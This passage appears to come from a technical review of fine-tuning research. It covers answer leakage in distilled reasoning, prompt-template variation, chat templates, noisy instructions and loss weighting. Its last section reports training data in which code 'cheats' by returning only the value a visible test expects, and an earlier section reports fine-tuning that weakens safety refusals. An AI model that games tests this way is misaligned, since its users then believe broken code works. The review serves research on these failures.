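*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tests the effect of changing the leaked answer. A student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. One teacher sees the correct answer, while another has a learned prompt and no answer. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a random wrong one, the first teacher's reasoning ended at that wrong answer four to five times as often as the second teacher's. Some of its reasoning chains argued for the wrong option and then ruled out the right one. The teacher shown the answer was also less useful, with a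 gain of only 0.3 points in mathematics, compared with 8.1 for the teacher with the learned prompt.

Telling the writer to hide the answer is not a reliable repair. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, had a large model write reasoning for 100,000 chat requests with a reference answer in view, sometimes with an instruction not to reveal it until the end. To see how far the answer steered the writing, they measured how much it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token:

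$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (u_t - v_t)$$

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning. For token t, u is the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, given only the question and the reasoning so far, and v is its uncertainty given the answer as well. The instruction to hide the answer reduced the overlap in words but raised this score from 47.5 to 52.5 on a rescaled range. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it. The score fell to 33.3 when the writer first drafted an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in.

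They trained Qwen3-8B on these chains, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy was 35.0% with the instruction to hide the answer and 44.2% with a refined version of the outline method. The leak cannot account for the whole fall, because the chat requests contained little mathematics at this level and the comparison includes no student trained on blind chains. The differences between the versions are better evidence of the leak's effect, since they all used the same requests.

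The instruction "derive first" helped a lot in one study, while "don't reveal it" hardly helped in the other. The wording may explain the difference, since the first instruction calls for a fresh derivation and the second only for concealment. But the two studies also used different training data, writers and tests. Their results also differ on multiple-choice science. Peng and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B drop from 58.1% to 49.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where Lee and colleagues found no penalty. However, the untrained model in Lee and colleagues' study scored only 41.9%, so it had less ability to lose.

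### When answer hints help

The practice that Lee and colleagues criticise has a well-known success behind it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used answer hints on purpose. Their model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters and weak reasoning by current standards. The method is a loop:

1. The model attempts every training question, guided by a few worked examples.
2. Where it fails, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
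3. The developer keeps the chains that end in the correct answer and deletes the hints.
4. The original model trains on these chains, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

Without hints, the loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because it gets no training signal from the ones it fails. Adding hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but hinted chains covered just 0.5% of that training set. Hints also helped the model learn addition faster. After one round, its accuracy on two-digit sums went from under 1% to 32%, and it could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once.

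These gains are compatible with the losses in the later study because the comparisons differ. In STaR, the hinted questions would otherwise have had no chain, so hints added harder questions and more data. Lee and colleagues' main experiment used only problems that the model had solved without help, so hints could not add new ones.

To test a case closer to STaR, Lee and colleagues took a full set of blind chains and added hinted chains for the problems the model had failed. For Qwen3-8B, the hinted chains made up 45.8% of the combined set, and adding them lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a weaker model, they made up 27.6% and lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 90.7%. The weaker model had scored 79.6% before any training, so a developer who compared the model trained on the combined set only with the untrained model would see a gain of 11 points and wrongly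 conclude that the hints had helped.

Hints therefore make most sense when a model solves too few problems to learn from its own successes. They also work better when a correct answer requires sound working. In STaR's addition task, the model wrote out each column and carry in a fixed format, and a mistake there almost always led to a wrong final answer, so checking the answer also checked the steps. Checking the answer is a much weaker test of the reasoning in multiple-choice questions. GPT-J could guess one of five options correctly about 20% of the time, and in some of its chains it only asserted that the correct option had the property in question. Zelikman and colleagues left open the problem of how to filter out such reasoning.

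For open-ended requests, showing the answer may even help. Peng and colleagues compared training on blind chains with training on chains written with a reference answer in view. On a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, the blind chains scored 45.2, plain use of the answer 44.0, the outline method 48.2, and its refined version 55.1. Some of that gain may come from the reference answers, which a stronger model had improved over several rounds, while the blind chains led to their writer's own answers.

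## Experiments with fixed and varied prompt templates

Experiments are needed to find out whether a model tuned on a fixed request will follow a different one, because the training data alone can't settle this. In the best-known test, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) kept the request fixed throughout training but blamed the resulting failures on SFT itself.

### The claim that SFT memorizes

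Chu and colleagues used two tasks whose rules appear in the prompt. One is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four playing cards, using each once, into a formula that equals 24. In the training prompts, the jack, queen and king each count as 10. In the test prompts, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of these cards. The other task is street navigation, in which the model trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested with relative ones such as "slightly left".

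Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with some SFT so that it answered in the right format. From that checkpoint, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of hands solved or navigation steps that were correct under the new rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
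|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL training also used only one set of rules, but it improved the model's performance under the other set. Chu and colleagues concluded that models tend to memorize their training data under SFT and learn rules that transfer under RL.

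They also tested whether the training data could be responsible by replacing the perfect answers with attempts at the card game that included mistakes and a checker's feedback. SFT still lost accuracy under the new rule, and they took this as evidence that the cause is the nature of SFT and not its data. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) repeats this inference. But only the attempts varied, and a king still counted as 10 in every training example, so the experiment could not rule out the fixed prompt as the cause.

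### Renaming the moves in Sokoban

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The main task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A search program solved puzzles with one box on six-by-six grids, which gave 3,981 training examples. Each example pairs a position with the correct next move, and every prompt uses the names up, down, left and right for the moves.

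The test prompts rename the moves without making the puzzles harder. In one version the moves are the numbers 1 to 4, in another the letters A to D, and in a third an arbitrary set of symbols (an asterisk, an ampersand, 1 and M). Lin and colleagues also used the card game, with 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' 800,000 training examples. In their simplest card-game tests, all face cards count as 5 or as 7.

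Early in training, both models mostly used the new names when the prompt asked for them. They soon stopped, and success on the renamed puzzles rose briefly before falling to near zero. This bears on the objection from pretraining, because the models could already follow the instruction and training on a fixed instruction stopped them from doing so.

### The fake environment

A score of zero on renamed puzzles has two possible explanations. The unfamiliar prompt may have left the model unable to play, or the model may have played well but answered with the old names, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

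To test whether a model follows new instructions, ignores them, or is confused by them, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment. The prompt gives the new instructions ("1 means up"), but the scoring program accepts only the old answers ("up"). A model that follows the new instructions succeeds under normal scoring and fails in the fake environment. A model that ignores them does the reverse, and a confused model fails in both.

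The table shows the share of Sokoban puzzles solved after training on answers without reasoning. The ranges cover the three sets of new names.

| Model | Training prompts | Familiar names | New names | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fixed | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | Varied | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0 |
| Llama | Fixed | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Varied | 0.91 | 0.85–0.91 | 0 |

With fixed prompts, Qwen solved none of the renamed puzzles under normal scoring but 93% in the fake environment. It could still play Sokoban but answered "up" where the prompt called for "1".

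For the varied prompts, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each training example and used them as the names of the moves. The prompt explained which word meant which move. If s is the position, a(s) the best move and m the mapping from moves to names, the correct response is

$$y = m(a(s))$$

A model can ignore the mapping m without losing accuracy unless m changes from one example to the next, in which case it must read m to predict the response. The broadband company could do something similar by giving the teams different codes in each prompt, such as "answer K for Billing and T for Network".

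This kind of variation has a narrow effect, though. The training data reward looking up the names of the moves. The tests measure the same skill, so they don't show whether the model would notice a change to a part of the prompt that stayed fixed, such as a new goal of keeping the boxes *off* the targets.

### An exception in the card game

On the card game, Llama showed the same pattern as in Sokoban. After training with fixed prompts, it solved 71% of hands under the rule used in training, none when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and 68% in the fake environment.

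Qwen did not fit the pattern. It solved 61% of hands under the familiar rule and 23% to 25% under the new ones, but only 1% in the fake environment. If it had kept using the old rule, it would have scored about 61% there too. So a fixed prompt hurt Qwen's performance under new rules for some reason other than continued use of the old rule. Varying the card values in training still raised its scores under the new rules to about 70%. It also raised its score under the familiar rule to 78%, perhaps because varied values gave the model practice with more combinations of numbers.

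Lin and colleagues' results for the card game don't support their claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, which is the rule in the original test, varied prompts raised success only from 6% to 7% for Qwen and from 0% to 6% for Llama. Chu and colleagues' card test confounds following a new rule with solving harder problems, because the model must both accept new card values and do arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appear in training.

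### Reasoning steps and harder problems

Lin and colleagues compared models trained on answers alone with models trained to write out their reasoning first, and found that chains of thought help with the harder problems. The results below are the share of problems Qwen solved. The hardest Sokoban puzzles have a ten-by-ten grid and two boxes.

| Training | Sokoban, new names | Sokoban, hardest puzzles | Cards, face cards 11–13 | Cards, five per hand |
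|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, answers only | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 0.84–0.92 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompts, reasoning | 0.22–0.80 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Varied prompts, reasoning | 0.97–1.00 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| RL | 0.55–0.76 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Varied prompts made the model follow new names but did not help it solve harder puzzles. Reasoning had nearly the opposite effect. It raised success on the 11–13 rule from 6% to 86% even with fixed prompts, but gave only partial protection against renamed moves. Llama trained on reasoning with fixed prompts solved 21% to 43% of the renamed puzzles, and 32% in the fake environment, so it still often used the old names. The two changes worked best together. (The section on length returns to problems that need more steps than those in training.)

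These results are weaker evidence that SFT matches RL in general. The reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task. They sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones, so SFT partly taught the models what Qwen had learned through RL. The RL models used for comparison were also weak on some tests. Llama after RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles with the familiar names, though it beat the best SFT model on five-card hands, by 37% to 23%.

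The study covers only two tasks and two models. For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions (excluding the fake environment), which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. This choice of checkpoint can't explain the main result, because the models trained on fixed prompts were selected the same way and still solved none of the renamed puzzles.

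### Why RL might cope better with a fixed prompt

RL also trains on a fixed prompt, so the data alone do not explain why it did better in Chu and colleagues' experiment. It may have done better because it changes the model less. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did. They tested this explanation by adding a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from their original values.

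With a strong penalty for moving away from the base model, Llama's success on renamed Sokoban puzzles rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, and its success in the fake environment fell to zero. But its success with the familiar names dropped from 92% to 77%. The penalty hurt performance more on the card game, where Llama solved only 15% of hands under the familiar rule. So staying close to the base model preserves some of its ability to follow instructions, but also limits what the model can learn. Varied prompts gave better results in Sokoban without this trade-off.

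Later work on mathematics also counts against a general rule that SFT memorizes. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on a set of difficult science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit constraints, had risen from 64.2% to 68.9%. Many scores fell at first and then recovered.

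In Lin and colleagues' fixed-prompt runs, by contrast, further training destroyed instruction following. The data probably explain much of the difference, since a model is less able to learn a shortcut from thousands of varied problems with long solutions than from one puzzle format with one-word answers. Still, Ren and colleagues' result depends on the model, and InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. Training on the long chains of thought also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

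Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons often give RL more data. In their setup, RL sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, while SFT usually trained on one correct answer. When they gave SFT as many sampled answers as RL, about 138,000, Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as the RL model on reasoning tests outside mathematics. About 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but including them improved the result, possibly because they contained useful intermediate steps.

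The most effective SFT data in this study came mostly from the RL-trained model, so RL still contributed. Some scores also seem to depend on answer format. In the experiments with one answer per question, several SFT models scored around 1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where random guessing should score about 10%. The scoring program probably failed to find many of their answers.

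### Rewording without changing the meaning

Lin and colleagues vary their prompts in ways that change which response is correct. Developers more often vary only the wording, which should at least make a model less dependent on particular phrases.

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested in *PAFT* how much it helps to vary the wording of prompts during training. They had ten language models write prompts for each task, used 400 for training and kept 50 others for testing. They tuned Llama 3 8B on five multiple-choice datasets covering everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, switching to a new randomly chosen prompt every few training steps. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 test prompts.

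| Model | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| Tuned on one prompt written by a person | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| Tuned on varied prompts | 87.5 | 1.3 |

Training on prompts with varied wording made the model more accurate and more consistent. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a word refers to, the spread was 8.0 points after training on a single prompt and about 1.2 after training on varied ones. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so prompts.

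Tuning on a single prompt reduced the spread in scores compared with the base model on all five datasets. Wei, Shu and colleagues describe fixed prompts as undermining robustness, but this is true only relative to varied prompts. Choi, whose work a later section covers, also found that fixed-prompt training can reduce sensitivity. Part of the reduction may come from higher accuracy, because scores have less room to vary as they approach 100%. Testing only the tuned model can't show whether tuning caused its sensitivity to wording, so the base model needs the same test.

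The 50 test prompts came from the same ten language models as the training prompts, so the two sets may share a style. Users of the tuned model could word their requests in ways that none of those models would.

### How many templates are enough

*Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model* (2025) used a harder test, with 25 handwritten templates. The researchers tuned two LLaVA models, which answer questions about images, on the same 665,000 examples each time, but varied the number of training templates from 10 to 15,000. A program generated these training templates by filling 24 sentence patterns with synonyms, so "give me a response to the question" could become "provide me the correct answer to the question".

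Average accuracy rose with the number of templates and then fell. The model with 7 billion parameters did best with 5,000 templates, and the model with 13 billion did best with 100. The table compares these two models with models tuned on the original data, using averages over five tests with the handwritten templates. The last column shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst template.

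| Model | Training templates | Accuracy (%) | Best–worst gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original data | 48.6 | 14.2 |
| 7B | 5,000 | 54.6 | 6.5 |
| 13B | Original data | 53.8 | 11.0 |
| 13B | 100 | 56.4 | 8.6 |

The smaller model gained more in both accuracy and consistency. For the larger one, the gap between templates shrank on three tests but grew on the other two.

The exact peaks are not very reliable, because the researchers trained one model of each size for each number of templates, scored each on only 100 questions per test, and used the same tests to choose the best number. That number also differed from test to test. The researchers suggest that stronger models need fewer templates, but a comparison of two models can't establish this. The results better support the more modest conclusions that some variety helps and that adding thousands more templates can bring no further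 gain or even reduce accuracy.

The number of templates is also a poor measure of variety. Fifteen thousand templates from 24 patterns share much of their structure, and all are prompts for the same task. For the broadband company, ten quite different ways of asking who should handle a ticket might be more useful than a thousand versions with swapped synonyms.

### Removing the chat template

The layout around a request usually stays the same even when the request varies. Most instruction-tuned models use a chat template, a fixed frame of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a broad set of instructions, with or without such a template, and then varied the format at test time. The scores are percentages.

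| Training and test format | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following constraints (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tuning | 26.2 | 18.0 | 25.6 | 54.1 |
| Chat template in both | 39.4 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 48.7 |
| Chat template in training only | 23.9 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 48.8 |
| No chat template in either | 43.6 | 31.4 | 12.8 | 51.0 |

Without the chat template, the model that had trained with it scored slightly below the base model on the mathematics and constraint tests, so its gains from tuning appeared only when the template was present. The template was not necessary, however, because the model that trained and ran without it did slightly better on both tests. This fits Jain and colleagues' view of tuning as a thin wrapper over existing abilities, although we can't tell from scores alone what changed inside the network.

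A mismatch does not hurt every task. Knowledge scores barely changed, and programming scores nearly doubled when the chat template was absent. Yun and colleagues suggest that programming prompts already have enough structure. Those prompts look like the start of a code file, so a model that continues the text, as a base model would, may do well.

They also tried picking a chat format at random from several at inference. The score on constraints rose to 53.4%, far above any matched condition, and the mathematics score was 43.9%. This result fits poorly with the idea that only matching formats matters.

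The chat template a model was tuned on can also reduce the variety of what it writes. Yun and colleagues asked a tuned model for a random news item 1,024 times. With a plain prompt, the topics included sports, health and politics, but with the full chat template, the items were overwhelmingly about science. Mixing several chat templates did not reliably restore variety, perhaps because they all mark conversation turns in much the same way.

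### Changing the template to preserve safety

Because tuning ties behaviour to a template, a developer can keep some behaviour unchanged by deliberately using different templates for tuning and deployment. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues applied this to safety in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024). Earlier work had found that tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics, with or without its recommended safety prompt, a paragraph telling the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. They then sent it 400 harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4 rated as most harmful on its scale.

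| Safety prompt in tuning | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no tuning) | Yes | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| No | No | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| No | Yes | 30.0 | 1.1 |

Using the safety prompt during both tuning and inference gave the worst safety result of the four combinations, worse than leaving it out of both. Tuning without the prompt and then adding it at inference cut harmful responses to 1.1% but lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 points. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change reduced harmful responses from 27.0% to 4.5% and lowered the score by less than a point.

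A likely reason is that the mathematics data contain no refusals, so a model tuned with the safety prompt in every example learns to comply whenever that prompt appears. Tuning without the safety prompt leaves its earlier link with refusing harmful requests largely intact.

The benefit depends on which template the developer switches to. When Lyu and colleagues tuned Llama with the safety prompt and then tested it in a plain-text format without chat markers, harmful responses rose to 63.0%, from 16.3% for the untuned model in that format. Tuning without the safety prompt and adding it when the model is used also gives less protection against deliberate attacks. It reduced harmful responses only from 23.7% to 15.0% on prompts that an algorithm had optimised to break the model's safeguards.

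## Experiments that simplify, corrupt or remove the instructions

Researchers have trained models on instructions reduced to a list of labels, on instructions with their words scrambled, and on no instructions at all, and scores have often fallen only slightly. If a tuned model did well because it understood instructions, these changes should lower its score much more.

### Cutting instructions down to the labels

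Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two worked examples, and an input.

Researchers in one study tested the task definitions by keeping only the list of allowed labels for classification tasks and deleting the whole definition for other tasks. A model trained and tested on these reduced instructions did almost as well as one with full definitions, whether it had 10 or 800 training examples per task. They then tested the worked examples in the instructions by replacing them during training with ones that had the right format but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and slightly hurt performance with 200.

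Both kinds of altered prompt still identified the task, since those with cut-down definitions kept two correct worked examples and those with wrong examples kept a full definition. The model may therefore have needed one or the other rather than ignoring both. Wrong examples at test time also lowered its score, which shows that it used the examples.

### A baseline that only guesses

Kung and Peng then compared tuned models with a baseline that picks at random from each task's allowed labels. The table covers classification tasks, where an answer is correct only if it matches the label exactly. Other researchers had tuned the T0 model on a different set of tasks.

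| Model | Answers that are allowed labels (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5, untuned | 27 | 12.8 |
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.6 |
| T5, tuned on 1 example per task | 97 | 43 |
| T5, tuned on 10 examples per task | 96.2 | 44.3 |
| The same, restricted to allowed labels | 100 | 47.1 |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 |
| T0, restricted to allowed labels | 100 | 51.3 |

Tuning on one example per task raised accuracy by 30 points, but only to the level of guessing. The untuned model failed mostly because its answers weren't allowed labels. When it did give an allowed label, it was right about 47% of the time (12.8 out of 27), compared with about 44% for the tuned model. Tuning on one example per task therefore seems to have taught the model little more than to answer with an allowed label.

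Matching the baseline doesn't prove that the tuned model was guessing. An average of 43% could combine tasks it does well with tasks it gets systematically wrong. The baseline is also given the list of labels, whereas the model has to find it in the prompt for an unfamiliar task, which takes a little instruction following. The match also holds only for a small model with very little data. With 200 examples per task, the same T5 reached 52%, and LLaMA 7B, also tuned on these tasks, reached 59.2% with full definitions and 56.6% with cut-down ones.

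The T0 rows show how much the form of the answer can distort a comparison. T0 scored below the random-guessing baseline until Kung and Peng restricted its output to the allowed labels. It then beat both that baseline and the T5 model tuned on 10 examples per task.

Larger models benefit more from definitions. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) retrained models on the same collection with parts of the definitions missing. The scores below are for classification tasks and measure word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. Choosing a random label scores 53.4.

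| Definition in training and testing | T5, 770M parameters | T5, 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Full, without the labels and their meanings | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Full, with the words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Full | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Category, domain, type of reasoning and label list | 59.3 | 73.4 |

The full definition added about 7 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one, so Kung and Peng's result on a small model understates how much instructions can help. The larger model's score fell by 9.5 points when Yin and colleagues kept the list of labels but deleted the sentences explaining what each label means. These explanations mattered most for labels the models had already seen in other tasks, probably because a label such as "yes" can mean different things in different tasks. A short form with a few facts about the task worked as well as the prose definition,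 so the careful wording contributed little.

### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced every instruction in 1,030 instruction-response pairs with an empty string, then tuned two base models on the responses alone. This "response tuning" teaches a model what responses look like, but the data doesn't connect any response to a request.

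Response tuning, which trains a model on responses without their instructions, raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama 2 7B from 2.4% to 43.3% and that of OLMo 7B from 4.7% to 43.7%. In AlpacaEval, another language model chooses the better of two responses to the same instruction, with a correction for length. The opponent was the same base model tuned on complete instruction-response pairs, so equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The OLMo result is more informative because OLMo's developers did not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining.

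One reading is that the base model could already match responses to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by checking how often

$$p_\theta(r \mid i) > p_\theta(r' \mid i)$$

where r is the correct response to instruction i, and r′ is a good response to some other instruction. This held for 80.4% of pairs in the base version of Llama 2 and 77.4% in the tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model may therefore prefer the right response to other responses while giving all of them too little probability to write any. Response tuning raises the probability of the whole group, and the model's existing preference does the rest. But this is an easy test. The other response is usually about another subject, so a model can pass by matching topics, without telling "list the benefits" from "list the risks".

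The other reading is that the benchmark rewards style. Hewitt and colleagues combined three handwritten rules with the untuned Llama 2's predictions. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of them uses the instruction, yet they raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Tuning only on poems had a similar effect (23.7%), and the resulting model still wrote ordinary recipes when asked. Base models often ramble or repeat themselves, and a judge will mark them down for that regardless of their capabilities.

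The two readings are compatible. The base model must supply relevant content, since a polished response on the wrong subject should still lose, but much of the gap between base and tuned models on this benchmark comes from presentation. However, response tuning can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks. If the broadband company trained its model only on sentences such as "Network should handle this ticket", the model would learn the form of the sentence and how often each team appears, but not which faults each team handles.

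### Adding a phrase that changes nothing

A tuned model may react to words in an instruction without using their meaning. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, tested this, without any further training, on three models tuned with FLAN, the set of templates that Wei, Bosma and colleagues began. They added a phrase that should not affect the answer, such as "without generating unrelated text", to the request "Answer the following question". They varied "unrelated" with ten near-synonyms and replaced "text" with eight nouns that are prominent in the FLAN templates, such as "questions" and "summaries".

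Each cell below gives accuracy on MMLU and then on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | No added phrase (%) | Phrase with "text" (%) | Phrase with a template noun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL (3B) | 47.1 / 33.7 | 46.8 / 30.3 | 45.8 / 26.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL (11B) | 52.5 / 41.0 | 49.1 / 33.1 | 45.8 / 31.2 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20B) | 53.1 / 34.5 | 48.8 / 20.9 | 33.3 / 14.7 |

The phrase lowered scores more with a template noun than with "text", and the largest model's scores fell the most. FLAN-UL2's MMLU score fell by 35.1 points with "questions" but by only 1.2 with "answers".

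Suzuki and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting to the templates. That is plausible, but they tested no base models and no models tuned on other templates, so tuning on FLAN may not be the cause. Some of the loss probably also comes from answers in the wrong form. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but FLAN-UL2 scored only 18% with "questions" in the phrase. The scoring required an exact match, so the model may have lost points by writing something other than an option, perhaps a question of its own.

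### Training on noisy instructions

If models depend too much on exact wording, damaging the wording in training might help. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four base models on about 123,000 examples, with noise in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions. They removed common function words, shuffled words, added spelling mistakes, or randomly deleted, replaced or inserted words. They left the inputs and responses unchanged.

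Most of the gains from training on noisy instructions were small. Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.1% on MMLU after training on clean instructions and 78.6% after training on noisy ones. With noisy test instructions, the scores were 71.4% and 72.8%. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores hardly changed. The largest benefit on these two tests was for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on BBH with noisy instructions. Training on clean instructions lowered its score from 54.9% to 50.6%, while training with noise in half of them left it at 54.8%. The noise prevented this drop but did not make the model more robust than it was before tuning.

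The study's noisy mathematics test is hard to interpret. The untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9% with clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of them were noisy, and 42.7% when all of them were. More noise should not raise accuracy, so the scoring was probably faulty.

Shuffling all the words in every training instruction did not clearly harm performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3% on BBH with clean instructions after this tuning, compared with 60.9% after ordinary tuning. A shuffled instruction still contains all its words, and the input and response give further clues, so the model can usually infer the task.

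Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise acts as regularization, making training examples harder to memorise and so discouraging reliance on exact phrases. This should help when the damaged instruction still identifies the task, but it should do harm when the damage changes the correct response and the training data keeps the old one. If the broadband company's data included requests for the team that should *not* handle a ticket, randomly deleting "not" would train the model to ignore that word. Varied prompts like those in the Sokoban experiment avoid this problem because the response changes along with the instruction.

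### Putting loss on the prompt

The usual SFT loss covers only the response, so a model gets no direct training in predicting the instruction. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, included the prompt as well, apart from fixed template markers, and called this Instruction Modelling. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave the two parts separate weights. Their loss, Weighted Instruction Tuning, is in essence

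$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\left[\lambda_p \sum_j \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda_r \sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and n is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The weights λp and λr apply to prompt and response tokens. Setting λp to 0 and λr to 1 gives the usual loss, and setting both to 1 gives roughly Instruction Modelling.

Shi and colleagues found that Instruction Modelling helps most when prompts are long and responses short, or when there are few training examples. On one dataset with long prompts and short responses, it raised Llama 2 7B's win rate on an earlier version of AlpacaEval from 4.4% to 9.8%. It made almost no difference on LIMA (33.1% and 32.9%), the set of 1,030 examples that Hewitt and colleagues also used, perhaps because LIMA's responses are long.

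Shi and colleagues offer overfitting as the explanation. Short responses contain few tokens to learn from, so the model soon memorises them, whereas Instruction Modelling also trains it to predict the prompts. They report that models trained this way had a higher loss on the training data but a lower loss on new data, and copied less from the training responses. On 18 standard tasks, Instruction Modelling mainly limited the drop in scores from tuning, which also fits this explanation. The untuned Llama 2 7B averaged 49.3, ordinary tuning on seven datasets lowered this to between 45.3 and 48.8, and Instruction Modelling gave between 47.5 and 49.6.

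Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, one for each of 35 pairs of prompt and response weights on 15 combinations of model and dataset. The usual loss never gave the best average score, and equal weights of 1 did so only once. The best pair beat the usual loss by a relative 6.55% on average, with a range of 0.45% to 20.25%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best weights using the same tests that measured the gain. The best weights varied, though a prompt weight of 0.6 or less usually worked best. In many cases, training on the prompts alone still improved instruction following over the base model. Like the response tuning results, this is further evidence that much of the ability does not come from pairing instructions with responses.

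If the loss also covered the prompt, the broadband company's model would have to learn the real task, predicting "Network" from the complaint, because the leaked field "Closed by: *Network*" comes after the ticket text. The loss on the response would still reward copying the field, however, and none of these experiments tested which behavior would dominate.

### Naming an unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds the same instruction to every training prompt, asking for an unwanted behaviour that the responses contain, and removes it after training. It reduced false agreement in the experiment on greatest common divisors. Wichers and colleagues also tried it on programming data in which every solution cheats by returning only the value that a visible test expects. Training with an instruction that the code should work only on the provided test made the model cheat less and write more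 correct solutions when prompted without that instruction. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much worse.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then tuned GPT-4.1 on them with the added line "You always speak in Spanish." When prompted without that line, the tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. When they tuned with a line about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

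The researchers explain this by the size of the training updates, which are smaller for tokens the model already considers likely. The line about Spanish makes Spanish words likely from the start, so they produce small updates, while the capitals remain unlikely and produce a large one. One experiment supports this explanation, since a prompt whose meaning depended on an invented fact worked only after the researchers had taught the model that fact.

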